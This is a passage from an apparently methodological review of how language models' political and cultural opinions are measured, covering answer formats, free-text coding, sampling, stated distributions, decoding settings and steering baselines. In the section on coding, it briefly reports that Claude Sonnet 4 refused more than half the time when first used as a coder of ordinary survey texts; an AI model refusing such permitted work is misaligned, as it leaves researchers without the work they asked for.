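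They object that if a model takes no side by default, the side it takes when forced is poor evidence about its values. That seems right for anyone describing how a product behaves. The figures show only how forcing changes whether a model answers, not whether a threat changes which side it picks. They are also dated, since the seven commercial models that Bućan and colleagues tested in May 2026 almost always gave a label when the prompt required one.

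### Removing the options

Röttger and colleagues then kept the two models that had complied best, the newer GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B v0.1, and asked each to respond to every proposition in free text. They used ten writing prompts, such as requests for a personal blog post, an opinion piece or a podcast contribution. GPT-4 coded each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. For each proposition, the researchers compared the majority answer across the ten writing prompts with the majority answer across ten multiple-choice prompts.

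GPT-3.5 took opposite positions in the two formats on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. In every case, the model agreed with the proposition in the multiple-choice format and disagreed in free text.

On economic propositions, 67 percent of GPT-3.5's changes and 70 percent of Mistral's counted as moves to the right. On social ones, 85 and 69 percent counted as moves toward the libertarian end. A fall in *h*, the general tendency to agree in the earlier formula, could produce the whole shift when the models write freely, without any change in *t*, the political lean. If every change is from "agree" to "disagree", a change counts as rightward whenever agreeing was the left-wing answer. A sample of 200 texts that two of the researchers coded by hand is consistent with this explanation, with 79 percent disagreeing and 16 percent agreeing.

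The two formats also differed in more than their answer options. The multiple-choice prompts in this part of the study included the threat about losing a job, whereas the writing prompts cast the model as a blogger or a podcast guest. The writing prompts also demanded "a clear stance by either agreeing or disagreeing", so the model could choose its wording but still had to take a side. The reversals on about a third of the propositions are real, but they reflect the combined effect of all these changes.

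### The same questions in three formats

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. They put 158 OpinionQA questions about gender to Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B in three formats. They did not give the models a persona or steer them in any other way, so the results concern the baseline from which a researcher would measure a steering gain.

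One question was whether men or women in high political office are better at being honest and ethical. The closed format listed the survey's options with letters, in six orders. For the scaled format, Merzlyakova and colleagues turned each option into a statement, such as "Men in high political offices are better at being honest and ethical", and the model rated its agreement. They used scales of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points, each in both directions. The open format gave only the question, and another model, Qwen2.5-32B, matched the reply to one of the survey's options. The researchers ran every version of every question ten times.

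They compared the answers with those of the US public. The table converts their Wasserstein distances into alignment scores by subtracting each from one.

| Model | Closed | Scaled | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

Of the three models, Mistral is closest to the public in the closed format and furthest from it in the scaled one, while Gemma is furthest in the closed format and closest in the scaled one. Gemma's score varies by 0.16 between formats, but no two models differ by more than 0.05 within a format. A ranking of which model best represents Americans would therefore reflect the choice of format. The paper's commentary describes the open answers as falling between the other two formats, but in its detailed results they are furthest from the public for all three models on every distance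 measure.

The ranking for open answers also depends on the distance measure. Mistral comes first by Wasserstein distance and Llama by Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options.

The high scores in the scaled format come partly from the arithmetic, as Merzlyakova and colleagues acknowledge. They rescaled each option's rating to run from 0 to 1, averaged the ratings over the repeated runs, and divided each option's average by the total for all options. Suppose a model gives the first of four options 4 out of 5 for agreement and the other three 2 out of 5. The rescaled ratings are 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which become shares of 50, 17, 17 and 17 percent. These shares have an alignment score of 0.93 with the group from the first worked example, which split 40/30/20/10. If the same model, with the same preference, chose its favorite option every time in the closed format,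 that option would get a 100 percent share and the score would be 0.67.

This may also explain why alignment was substantially worse with two-point scales than with any longer scale. Adding points beyond four made little difference. On a two-point scale, the model in the example can only agree with the first statement and disagree with the others, which gives shares of 100, 0, 0 and 0 and brings the score back to 0.67. Two-point scales were also unstable. For Llama, reversing the scale's direction changed a combined distance measure by 0.137, when its average in the whole scaled format was only 0.171. Gemma tended to agree with whatever it read, and Mistral sometimes gave an answer that wasn't on the scale, "3 (There is no difference)".

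Option order also mattered in the closed format, but much less than the difference between formats. Across option orders in the four-option questions, Gemma's Wasserstein distance ranged from 0.267 to 0.285.

Merzlyakova and colleagues ran a second test on 360 items from BBQ, a benchmark of short stories about social stereotypes. In one story, a boy and a girl stay behind after a math class, and the question is which of them is bad at math. Half the stories don't give enough information to answer the question, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The bias score for these stories runs from −100 to 100, where 0 means no stereotyping on balance.

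| Model | Bias, closed | Bias, open | Correct, closed | Correct, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +16.4 | +1.4 | 63.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +15.7 | +7.9 | 50.1% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | +10.8 | +9.2 | 79.0% | 66.3% |

Mistral goes from the most biased of the three models with a closed list to the least biased in free text. The closed list already let models abstain by choosing an option such as "undetermined". Mistral passed over that option in more than a third of its answers, then gave an equivalent answer in free text nearly every time. Adding a neutral option evidently does not have the same effect as removing the list, at least for this model. Gemma, by contrast, abstained less in free text. Merzlyakova and colleagues caution that Qwen, which coded the replies, occasionally marked one as undetermined when it was not, so some of the fall in bias may come from coding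 errors.

All three models are small by 2026 standards, and the study covers one subject in one country. It shows that format can reverse a ranking, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens with larger models.

### Why studies disagree

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached the more favorable conclusion that large models are relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions, counting rephrasings and translations, on more than 300 topics. The models they tested included GPT-4o, and most had 34 to 70 billion parameters. They measured multiple-choice answers with first-token probabilities. For the open-ended version, they told the model to "give me arguments about the following question" and then asked Llama 3 70B which answer the passage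 leaned toward.

Model size is the obvious explanation for the difference from Röttger and colleagues' results, and Moore and colleagues suggest it, but the topics and coding also differ. Some of Moore and colleagues' topics are uncontroversial, such as Thanksgiving or national parks, and Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones. The Political Compass Test has few uncontroversial propositions. Moore and colleagues generally had the coder choose between support and opposition, so the coder had to assign even a balanced passage to one side, while Röttger and colleagues had a "neither" category.

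The two papers' findings may also conflict less than they appear to. Moore and colleagues measure inconsistency as a divergence that reaches its maximum, about 0.46, when a model completely reverses a two-way answer. Röttger and colleagues' two models reversed their answers on 31 to 37 percent of propositions. A model that completely reversed its answers on that share of questions and answered the rest identically would average about 0.14 to 0.17. On different questions about the same topic, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and human participants averaged 0.29. By that standard, a model that reverses its answers on a third of the propositions would still look relatively consistent.

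The percentages Moore and colleagues report for the two formats measure how consistent a model is across related questions within each format. The Yi model was 27 percent more consistent in multiple choice than in text, a Japanese model from Stability AI was 57 percent more consistent, and Llama 2 was 20 percent less consistent. These figures don't show whether a model's answers agree between formats, since a model could be perfectly consistent within each and still support euthanasia in one and oppose it in the other.

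Results from larger and newer models do not consistently support Moore and colleagues. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, compared scaled and open answers using 144 scenarios in eight languages. In each scenario a government restricts a right, for example by monitoring people in shelters after a hurricane. The model either rated the action from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse) or explained in a paragraph whether it was acceptable, and GPT-4.1 rated the paragraph on the same scale. In every language, the two formats gave similar results for Qwen 2.5 72B and Qwen 3 235B but very different results for Llama 3.3 70B, so model size cannot fully explain whether the formats agree.

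They also had four computer science students rate 20 of the English scenarios. The table shows how far some of the models' average scores were from the students' average of 2.86.

| Model | Scaled answer | Open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.14 | −0.60 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.09 | −0.23 |
| GPT-4o | +0.34 | +0.18 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | +0.39 | +0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +0.34 | +0.54 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.24 | +0.85 |

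None of the 11 models differed significantly from the students on the scale, but nine did in open text. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can look well calibrated in a constrained test and diverge in more natural use. Counting significant results overstates the contrast. Mistral Medium's gap became significant even though it shrank, and the average absolute gap across all 11 models rose from 0.22 to 0.44, so the gap grew but already existed on the scale. Four students are also a small reference group, especially as their own averages ranged from 2.10 to 3.60. They answered only on the scale, so the open-text comparison is between scores coded from the models' paragraphs and ratings the students chose themselves.

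The spread among the models is more informative because it doesn't depend on the students. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick were 0.10 apart on the scale but 1.45 apart in text, which is more than a third of the scale's length. The constrained format hid a large difference between models here, whereas it rearranged small differences with Merzlyakova and colleagues' questions.

In *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) collected 156,000 responses to the Political Compass Test from six models, using 420 variations of the prompt for each proposition. They found that closed and open answers led to different results. They also looked for tropes, their name for similar phrases that recur in a model's justifications, and found that models often gave much the same justifications even when the stances differed. If the justifications are more stable than the stances, then part of the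 conflict between formats comes from reducing a passage of argument to "agree" or "disagree", because two texts that make the same points can fall just on opposite sides of that boundary.

*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) tested cultural alignment with the World Values Survey and Hofstede's cultural dimensions, a set of scores that describe national cultures. Models matched the cultures better when the prompt did not force a response. Merzlyakova and colleagues found the opposite for open answers. However, they studied the spread of American opinion about gender rather than national cultures, and the effect of a format can depend on the target. Alignment scores also depend on how widely the answers are spread, so a better score in free text does not by itself show that the model represented the culture better.

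Khan and Casper's (2025) warning in *Randomness, Not Representation* applies to both results. They tested the assumption that cultural alignment is a property of the model rather than of the evaluation's design, and concluded that current survey-based methods have significant limitations. In a case study, they showed how narrow experiments and selective evidence can give an incomplete picture of a model's alignment.

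*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark called STONIC, which compared models' answers to a values questionnaire with their free-text responses to concrete situations. Within the same model, the two rankings of values had a median correlation of only 0.04. But a general question about whether one values security differs in content as well as format from a story in which security conflicts with something else, so the low correlation can't be attributed to format alone.

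These studies suggest that response format has more than a minor effect on measured opinions, but the typical size of that effect is hard to estimate. It varies between models and is larger on contested topics, and nearly every study used different coding rules.

### Coding as a measurement

Coding free text resembles using a thermometer that has its own calibration. Suppose a share *p* of a model's texts truly agree with a statement. If the coder wrongly marks a fraction *a* of the agreeing texts as disagreeing, and a fraction *b* of the disagreeing texts as agreeing, then

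measured agreement = p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b

The measured difference between two conditions, such as two models or two personas, is the true difference multiplied by 1 − a − b, where a and b are the coder's error rates in each direction. If both rates are 10 percent, a true difference of 60 points is measured as 48. This holds only if the error rates are the same in both conditions. A coder that reads hedged conservative texts as neutral and hedged liberal texts as supportive would introduce a false difference.

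The studies in this section used several kinds of coder and checked them to very different standards.

| Coder | Used by | Check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, three categories | Röttger and colleagues | 99 to 100% agreement with human codes on 200 texts |
| GPT-4.1, five-point scale | Samway and colleagues | 80% and 62% exact agreement with two human coders on 100 texts |
| Llama 3 70B, mostly two categories | Moore and colleagues | Median kappa of about 0.7 with two other models |
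| Qwen2.5-32B, the survey's options | Merzlyakova and colleagues | Manual inspection of random samples |

Human coders are the usual standard for judging other ways of coding free text, but they don't always agree. The two coders in Röttger and colleagues' study agreed on 195 of 200 texts (kappa 0.93), while the two in Samway and colleagues' study agreed on only 56 of 100 (kappa 0.43). Samway and colleagues used five grades, which are harder to apply than Röttger and colleagues' three categories, and the line between "strongly" and "conditionally" rejecting something is partly a matter of taste. Röttger and colleagues' texts were also easier to code because the prompts told the models to take a clear stance. Researchers use free text mainly to let a model qualify its answer, but the more freedom it has to do so, the less reliably anyone can score the answer.

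Using a separate model as the judge makes large studies affordable, and the model can do as well as a person. GPT-4.1 agreed with each of Samway and colleagues' human coders more often than the coders agreed with each other. Nearly all the disagreements were of one point, but every gap in the table of human rights scores above is smaller than that. Random errors of that size would largely cancel out over many texts, but errors from a judge that consistently reads conditional approval as neutrality would not. A judge can also refuse to answer, as Claude Sonnet 4 did more than half the time when Samway and colleagues first tried it with the same coding prompt.

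Sometimes a model codes its own text. Llama 3 did this in Moore and colleagues' study, where it coded its own answers as well as those of other models, and every model did it in the two free-text methods of *Survey Response Generation*. A model may read an ambiguous passage as supporting the option it would have picked anyway, which would make the two formats appear to agree. Moore and colleagues found no significant differences in their consistency results when they used GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus as coder, which gives some reassurance about their study. Agreement between models is still weaker evidence than agreement with people, since models may make the same mistakes. The voting results in *Survey Response Generation* support using self-coded answers for prediction, but they do not show that those answers match what the text expressed.

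Embedding similarity places a free-text answer on a scale without asking a model for a verdict. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The researcher writes a reference sentence for each point on the scale, measures how similar the model's answer is to each one, and converts the similarities into percentages. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) applies this method to simulated consumers, who describe in words how likely they are to buy a product.

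The problem it addresses appears in the paper's results for direct ratings. When GPT-4o saw images of the products and rated them from 1 to 5, it placed practically everything near the middle of the scale, with an average purchase intent of 2.96 and a standard deviation of only 0.11.

The rule for converting similarities into percentages can change the measured opinion even when the text and the embedding stay the same. For example, if a text has similarities of 0.62, 0.65, 0.71, 0.78 and 0.74 to the five reference sentences, dividing each by their total gives 18, 19, 20, 22 and 21 percent, an almost even spread. Subtracting the lowest similarity from all five before dividing gives 0, 8, 22, 40 and 30 percent, a fairly clear opinion. A researcher could make a model look more or less representative by changing only this rule.

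The validation for this method also concerns purchase intent, where one set of reference sentences can serve for every product. Political questions need new reference sentences for each item, and opposing answers such as "I support the ban" and "I oppose the ban" share their subject and most of their words. Researchers would have to check against human coders, for each question, whether embeddings separate such answers well enough.

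### Does free text show what a model really thinks?

Researchers disagree about which response format better reveals a model's real opinions. Some of the early Political Compass studies presented forced choice as a way to bring out biases that the model's usual caution hides. Röttger and colleagues argue instead that free text is in principle better suited to capturing a model's values, because it lets the model express neutrality or ambivalence.

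Their own results make it difficult to treat free text as the true measure of a model's opinions. Changing only the writing prompt, for example from a blog post to a podcast, led GPT-3.5 to contradict itself on 13 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 10. Both contradicted themselves more often in multiple choice (23 and 14), but the researchers point out that a model that disagrees with most propositions will look stable for that reason alone. They recommend making claims about particular settings instead of general claims about what a model believes.

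A language model may not have a single opinion for a survey to find. Röttger and colleagues discuss the view that a language model without further training is best understood as a role-player that can produce many characters, none of them the real one. Training a model to follow human preferences gives it default positions, so it makes sense to ask what those defaults are. The models they tested seemed to have firm defaults on some propositions and to draw from a range of opinions on others. If so, only some survey questions have an answer that reflects what the model really thinks, and changing the response format won't produce one for the rest.

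The defense of fixed options is mostly practical. Bernardelle and colleagues argue that the Political Compass Test gives a consistent and manageable basis for comparing models on a large scale. They also cite work by Rozado, who found that models' political biases point in the same direction across different tests. Rozado's finding is a fair reply to the objection that one particular questionnaire is arbitrary, but it does not answer the objection to questionnaires in general, because several questionnaires can agree with one another and still differ from what the model writes in an essay.

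Free text is better understood as one more response format. Its advantage is that it can resemble ordinary use, depending on the prompt. Few users ask an assistant to take a clear stance on 62 propositions in a row, and an instruction to do so removes the ambivalence that free text was supposed to allow. Samway and colleagues' request for a paragraph on whether a policy is acceptable is closer to something a person might type. The drawbacks of free text are the coder's errors and, in some studies, less consistent answers. Moore and colleagues found most models somewhat less consistent in free text, while Röttger and colleagues found their two models slightly more consistent.

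Merzlyakova and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask which kind of behavior matters for their purpose, rather than which format is most accurate in general. Researchers who want to predict a survey result have no particular reason to consider free text more valid, because the people in the comparison data also chose from a list. Those people might also have answered differently in free text.

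## Sampling, stated percentages and reasoning before the answer

An alignment score compares distributions, so a single answer from the model is not enough. There are four common ways to get a distribution from a steered model, and the spread of the answers means something different in each.

| Method | What the researcher does | Where the spread comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Asks the same question many times with one group prompt | Randomness in the model's replies |
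| Simulated individuals | Asks once for each of many described people | Differences between the descriptions, plus some randomness |
| Token probabilities | Reads the labels' probabilities from one query | The model's uncertainty about its first token |
| Stated distribution | Asks what percentage of the group would pick each option | The model's estimate of how divided the group is |

Suppose 60 percent of Democrats agree with a statement, and a model has learned this. If the prompt tells the model to answer as a Democrat, "agree" is the best guess, so repeated sampling could give 100 percent agreement. If the prompt asks what percentage of Democrats agree, the model can answer 60 percent. Simulated individuals would reproduce the split only if their descriptions include the traits that distinguish those who agree from those who don't, such as age or religion, and the model gives those traits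 the right weight.

Repeated sampling tends to produce answers that vary too little. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* sampled 200 answers to each of its descriptions and found that instruction-tuned models varied less than people. Base models gave less stable answers and many more invalid ones.

### Simulated individuals

The variation among simulated individuals has two parts:

total variance = variance between the personas' average answers + average variance of repeated answers within a persona

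Among real people, much of the variance in answers is between people who share a description. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured this variance and the variance due to the descriptions themselves, using 14,000 personas, each based on one respondent to the European Social Survey. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as these people. The attributes in the descriptions explained 19 percent of the variance in the real respondents' answers. In the simulated answers, the same attributes produced variance equal to 62 percent (Gemini) and 47 percent (GPT-5-mini) of the human total. The variance between repeated runs of the same persona was only 12 percent of the variance that the attributes left unexplained in people.

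By these figures, the total variance of Gemini's answers was almost 90 percent of the human total. A pooled distribution could therefore have about the right spread because exaggerated differences between types of people offset missing differences within each type.

Researchers can also have each simulated person give percentages instead of one answer. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) averaged such percentages across personas and compared this with counting one choice per persona. *When Synthetic Users Fail* tested the same two formats with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. On US attitude questions, percentages brought the pooled answers much closer to the public's, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.011 to 0.023, compared with 0.056 to 0.090 for single answers.

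Predictions for individuals hardly improved on those questions. The best model was right 58.9 percent of the time, the same accuracy as a simple table of how people with the same demographics usually answer. The models also exaggerated group differences in both formats. Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers. Asking for percentages improved the overall spread of answers but did not make the model represent each group much more accurately.

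### How many samples are enough

Sampling also introduces random error. The last column of the table shows the average total variation distance between a human group's 40/30/20/10 split and the sampled answers of a hypothetical model whose true probabilities match that split exactly.

| Samples | Chance of missing an option with 10% probability | Standard error of a 50% share | Average distance despite a perfect match |
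|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 22 points | 0.29 |
| 20 | 12% | 11 points | 0.14 |
| 100 | Below 0.01% | 5 points | 0.07 |

If a model picks an option 10 percent of the time, the chance that the option never appears in n samples is 0.9^n. The standard error of a share near 50 percent is √(0.25/n). A steering effect is the difference between two shares, so its standard error is larger than that of either share. With 20 samples before steering and 20 after, the standard error of a change near 50 percent is about 16 points.

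Adding questions makes an average score steadier but doesn't remove the distance in the last column, because sampling error can only move a perfect match away from its target. Sampling error can also make a steering gain look too large. A model that gives the same answer every time has no sampling error, so if a persona makes the answers more uniform, a small sample lowers the unsteered score more than the steered one.

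### Describing a group and sampling from it

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, used three datasets to compare ways of getting a distribution from a model. They took 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, with answers from Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and White people. From GlobalOpinionQA they took 100 questions on which countries disagreed strongly. They also created NYT Book Opinions, for which 346 people rated how likely they were to read books from a list of 235. Only about 18 people from each party or sex rated each book, so the human percentages in that dataset have considerable sampling error too.

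The models were steered toward a group's opinions with two kinds of prompt. A persona prompt asked for an answer from the group, and a few-shot prompt added five similar questions with the group's real percentages. The models expressed the group's opinions through token probabilities, a stated distribution, or a sequence of 30 answers such as "ABBBAABD", as if 30 members of the group had replied one after another.

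Meister and colleagues told a model the probability that a biased coin would land heads, then asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the number in the prompt. When the model instead stated percentages or wrote out a sequence of 30 flips, the results were much closer, which shows that the token probabilities did not reflect information the model had.

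The survey results followed the same pattern. The table gives the total variation distance from the human answers (lower is better), averaged over all three datasets and both kinds of steering.

| Model | Stated distribution | 30-answer sequence | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
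| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

An even spread over the options has a distance of 0.363, so token probabilities did worse than a method that uses no information about the group. The token probabilities put too much weight on one or two options. Temperature scaling, which raises each probability to a power and rescales the results, can flatten them without changing their order. It reduced GPT-4's distance to 0.273 but barely reduced Llama 3's, which was still 0.469. These results are a best case, because the researchers chose the amount of flattening that best fitted the human answers.

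Meister and colleagues define a knowledge-to-simulation gap:

gap = distance of the 30-answer sequence / distance of the stated distribution − 1

The gap ranges from 9 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44 percent for Claude 3 Opus. Part of it comes from the short length of the sequence, since even 30 random draws from the real human percentages would have a distance of 0.115 from them. If this error and the model's own error combine as independent random errors do, it would account for most of the gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo, about half for GPT-4 and less than a third for Opus. These shares are only rough estimates, but the larger gaps probably show a real difficulty with sampling.

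Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to estimate the percentages for the US opinion questions and the books. They left out GlobalOpinionQA because the workers would have needed detailed knowledge of other countries. The workers' estimates had a distance of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated distributions and 0.259 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Meister and colleagues consider the workers' estimates a weak standard, because people are known to misjudge the views of the opposing party and nobody would replace a survey with such guesses.

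Few-shot steering, which uses real examples, worked better than the persona prompt for the crowd workers and for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also reduced stereotyping. With a persona prompt, the models' simulated Democrats were "very unlikely" to read a given book 13 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for real Democrats.

### Knowledge of a group and answers as its member

A pollster can estimate how Republicans will vote without voting the same way. Similarly, an accurate stated distribution shows that a model has information about a group, but not that it would give those answers in those proportions when told to answer as a member.

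*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared stated percentages with token probabilities in three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, steered toward the 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. On 37 percent of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability. The stated percentages had higher alignment scores, at 0.84 to 0.88 compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the token probabilities. But the two methods' top choices were about equally close to the most common human answer, so the advantage came mainly from how the percentages were spread across the options. On a scale of evenness from 0 to 1, the human answers averaged 0.77, the stated percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and the token probabilities 0.17 to 0.51.

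Stated distributions were therefore slightly too flat, the same artifact that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with token probabilities. Without steering, Mongolia was the second-closest match to OLMo-3.1-32B's stated distributions among the 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happen to be spread nearly evenly, so a flat distribution fits them well.

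Liu and colleagues call the token probabilities the model's "behavior", which is accurate only for their task, where the model must reply with one letter. They propose a weighted average of the two distributions that usually keeps the top choice from the token probabilities. Across six models and three datasets, this raised agreement on the top choice from 71.6 to 95.6 percent but increased the distance to the human answers from 0.288 to 0.338. The weighted average may be useful for prediction, but it doesn't describe what the model estimates or how often it gives each answer.

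*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* relies entirely on answer distributions that models state directly. In English, a persona prompt raised GPT-5's alignment with China from 0.835 to 0.895 and with Germany from 0.883 to 0.913. These gains show that naming the country improved GPT-5's estimate of opinion there, but they don't show that GPT-5 adopted Chinese or German opinions.

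The unsteered baseline can also be a prediction. In *Speak vs. Know*, the unsteered prompt for a stated distribution leaves out the group but still tells the model to rely on its "understanding of how humans may respond". The model therefore predicts how people in general would answer, and subtracting that baseline from the steered result gives the difference between two predictions.

Stated distributions have a clear practical advantage for prediction. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested GPT-4o mini on 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. They divided the public into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. For each of the 1,680 combinations of group and question, they asked the model 20 times to answer as a random individual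 from the group, and separately asked it once what percentage of the group would give each answer.

Asking the model once for percentages gave a distribution closer to the real one than collecting 20 individual answers did in 77 percent of cases, and the normalized Wasserstein distance was 0.107 lower on average. The percentages also predicted the group's average answer better in 73 percent of cases. Their standard deviation was 0.042 too high on average. The standard deviation of the individual answers was 0.423 too low, largely because the model often gave the same answer all 20 times. When a human group was nearly unanimous, this repetition sometimes made the individual answers more accurate.

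The 20 prompts for each group and question were identical and didn't describe a specific person, so the answers could vary only through the model's randomness. The result shows that repeating one prompt this way is a poor way to simulate a divided group, but the experiment didn't test more detailed descriptions of individuals. The survey data also came out several months before the model's training cutoff, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that published results may have been in the training data. Remembered percentages would presumably help most when the model is asked to state a distribution.

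Stated distributions can be accurate on average but unreliable in some settings. Pham, Qu and colleagues describe them as frequently miscalibrated in *Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift*, and report that methods for predicting distributions often become less accurate when the culture or subject changes.

### Greedy decoding and reasoning first

Researchers who use generated answers must choose how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same reply. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Libovický compared the two methods on his 143 World Values Survey prompts, using four unsteered models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models either gave only a number or wrote a step-by-step justification first.

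His main measure rescales every question to run from 0 to 1, squares the difference between the model's answer and the population's average, and averages the squares over the questions. The table shows the distances from the US public for English prompts.

| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
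| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

On the same measure, the American and British publics are 0.009 apart, and the American and Iranian publics 0.046. Under greedy decoding, Mistral with reasoning is about four times as far from Americans as Iranians are, but when sampled it is about as close to them as some Western countries are to each other. Taking the square root makes the error easier to interpret. It is roughly 43 percent of the scale with greedy decoding and 15 percent with sampling.

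Sampling gave a smaller distance than greedy decoding in all eight comparisons. When Libovický sampled, reasoning before the answer reduced the distance for three of the four models but doubled it for EuroLLM. With greedy decoding, reasoning made the distance much larger for Mistral and Qwen. He recommends reasoning first and sampling at least 100 times, but his results support sampling more consistently than reasoning. The results also depend somewhat on the measure. By Kullback–Leibler divergence, Llama 3's number-only answers were further from the US public with sampling (2.99) than with greedy decoding (1.71).

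Greedy decoding can be especially misleading when a model reasons before answering, because it produces only one justification and the number that follows from it. Suppose a model would usually justify a 7 when sampled, but in so many different wordings that each one is very unlikely. If a stock justification for a 1 is more probable than any one of them, greedy decoding may produce the 1, even though the model would rarely give that answer when sampled.

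Sampling settings can also hide opinions. Libovický used a temperature of 0.7, which favors likely tokens, and nucleus sampling at 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 90 percent. If four answers have probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, applying these settings in that order changes them to 49, 33, 18 and 0 percent, so the last answer would never appear, however many samples the researcher drew.

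More recent evidence on reasoning is mixed. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against an unpublished 2010 survey about buying instant noodles in South Korea. The models answered directly, after free reasoning, or after reasoning in a set structure. Their answers matched the human distributions steadily less well as the prompts asked for more explicit reasoning. This result may not carry over from shopping choices to political opinions.

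Reasoning seems to do little harm when the model states a distribution. Gong and colleagues found that asking for a one-sentence justification reduced the average distance by only 0.003. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 in five of six English-language comparisons for China and Germany, although the two models also differ in their training. One explanation is that a model has to settle a question on which people disagree when it reasons toward a single answer, but not when it reasons about percentages.

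Reasoning also changes what token probabilities mean. If half of a model's chains of reasoning end in "agree" and half in "disagree", the final answer may have a probability of 99 percent in every chain, because the reasoning before it already implies that answer. A researcher who read that probability from one chain would think the model was nearly certain. Researchers have to sample many complete chains to recover the even split.

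### Correlations between answers

A model can match the public on every question and still combine the answers in ways that people do not. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický's self-correlation distance measures whether a model reproduces such patterns.

For people, he calculates the correlation between each pair of questions across respondents. For a model, he does the same across repeated runs, treating each run of the whole questionnaire as one respondent. He then compares the two tables of correlations:

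self-correlation distance = square root of the sum of (model correlation − human correlation)² over all entries in the table

Suppose a questionnaire has two questions, and the correlation between their answers is 0.3 among people and 0.8 among model runs. The difference of 0.5 would appear twice in the table, and the distance would be 0.71. Libovický's published values are evidently rescaled, so they are mainly useful for comparing with each other.

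The correlations between answers in the six countries in the study were 0.64 to 0.95 apart. Mistral with reasoning and sampling came closest to Americans on average answers, but its correlations were 1.62 away from theirs and too strong, with an overall strength of 2.80 compared with 1.66 for Americans. Llama 3 in the same setup was further away on average answers but had more realistic correlations, with a distance of 1.29 and a strength of 1.70.

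Part of this rigidity may come from the format. The models answered all the questions in one conversation, so they could see their earlier answers, and a run that began with high numbers may have continued with them. With 100 runs, each correlation also has a standard error of about 0.1, which increases the distance. The runs had no personas, so the "respondents" differed only through randomness.

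But steered models have a similar problem. Williams and colleagues argue that evaluating each question separately can miss the structure that links people's answers. In Suchecki and Florès's study, where every simulated respondent had a different description, the simulated answers to the 15 questions varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for real respondents.

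## Whether steering scores survive a change of format

Many published steering scores come from a single response format and may not hold in others. Because of the arithmetic of probabilities, subtracting the unsteered answers from the steered ones often doesn't remove the format's influence.

### Why subtracting a baseline is not enough

Suppose listing "agree" first adds 10 percentage points to a model's rate of agreement, whatever that rate would otherwise be. A persona that raises agreement from 50 to 73 percent then appears to raise it from 60 to 83 percent. The gain is 23 points either way, because the bias cancels.

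A bias can't always work like this, since percentages stop at 100. A constant bias of 30 points would put the steered model at 103 percent. Models compute logits and then convert them to probabilities, so a bias more plausibly adds to the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of agreeing divided by the probability of disagreeing:

log-odds of agreeing = model's own lean + steering + position bias

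probability of agreeing = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

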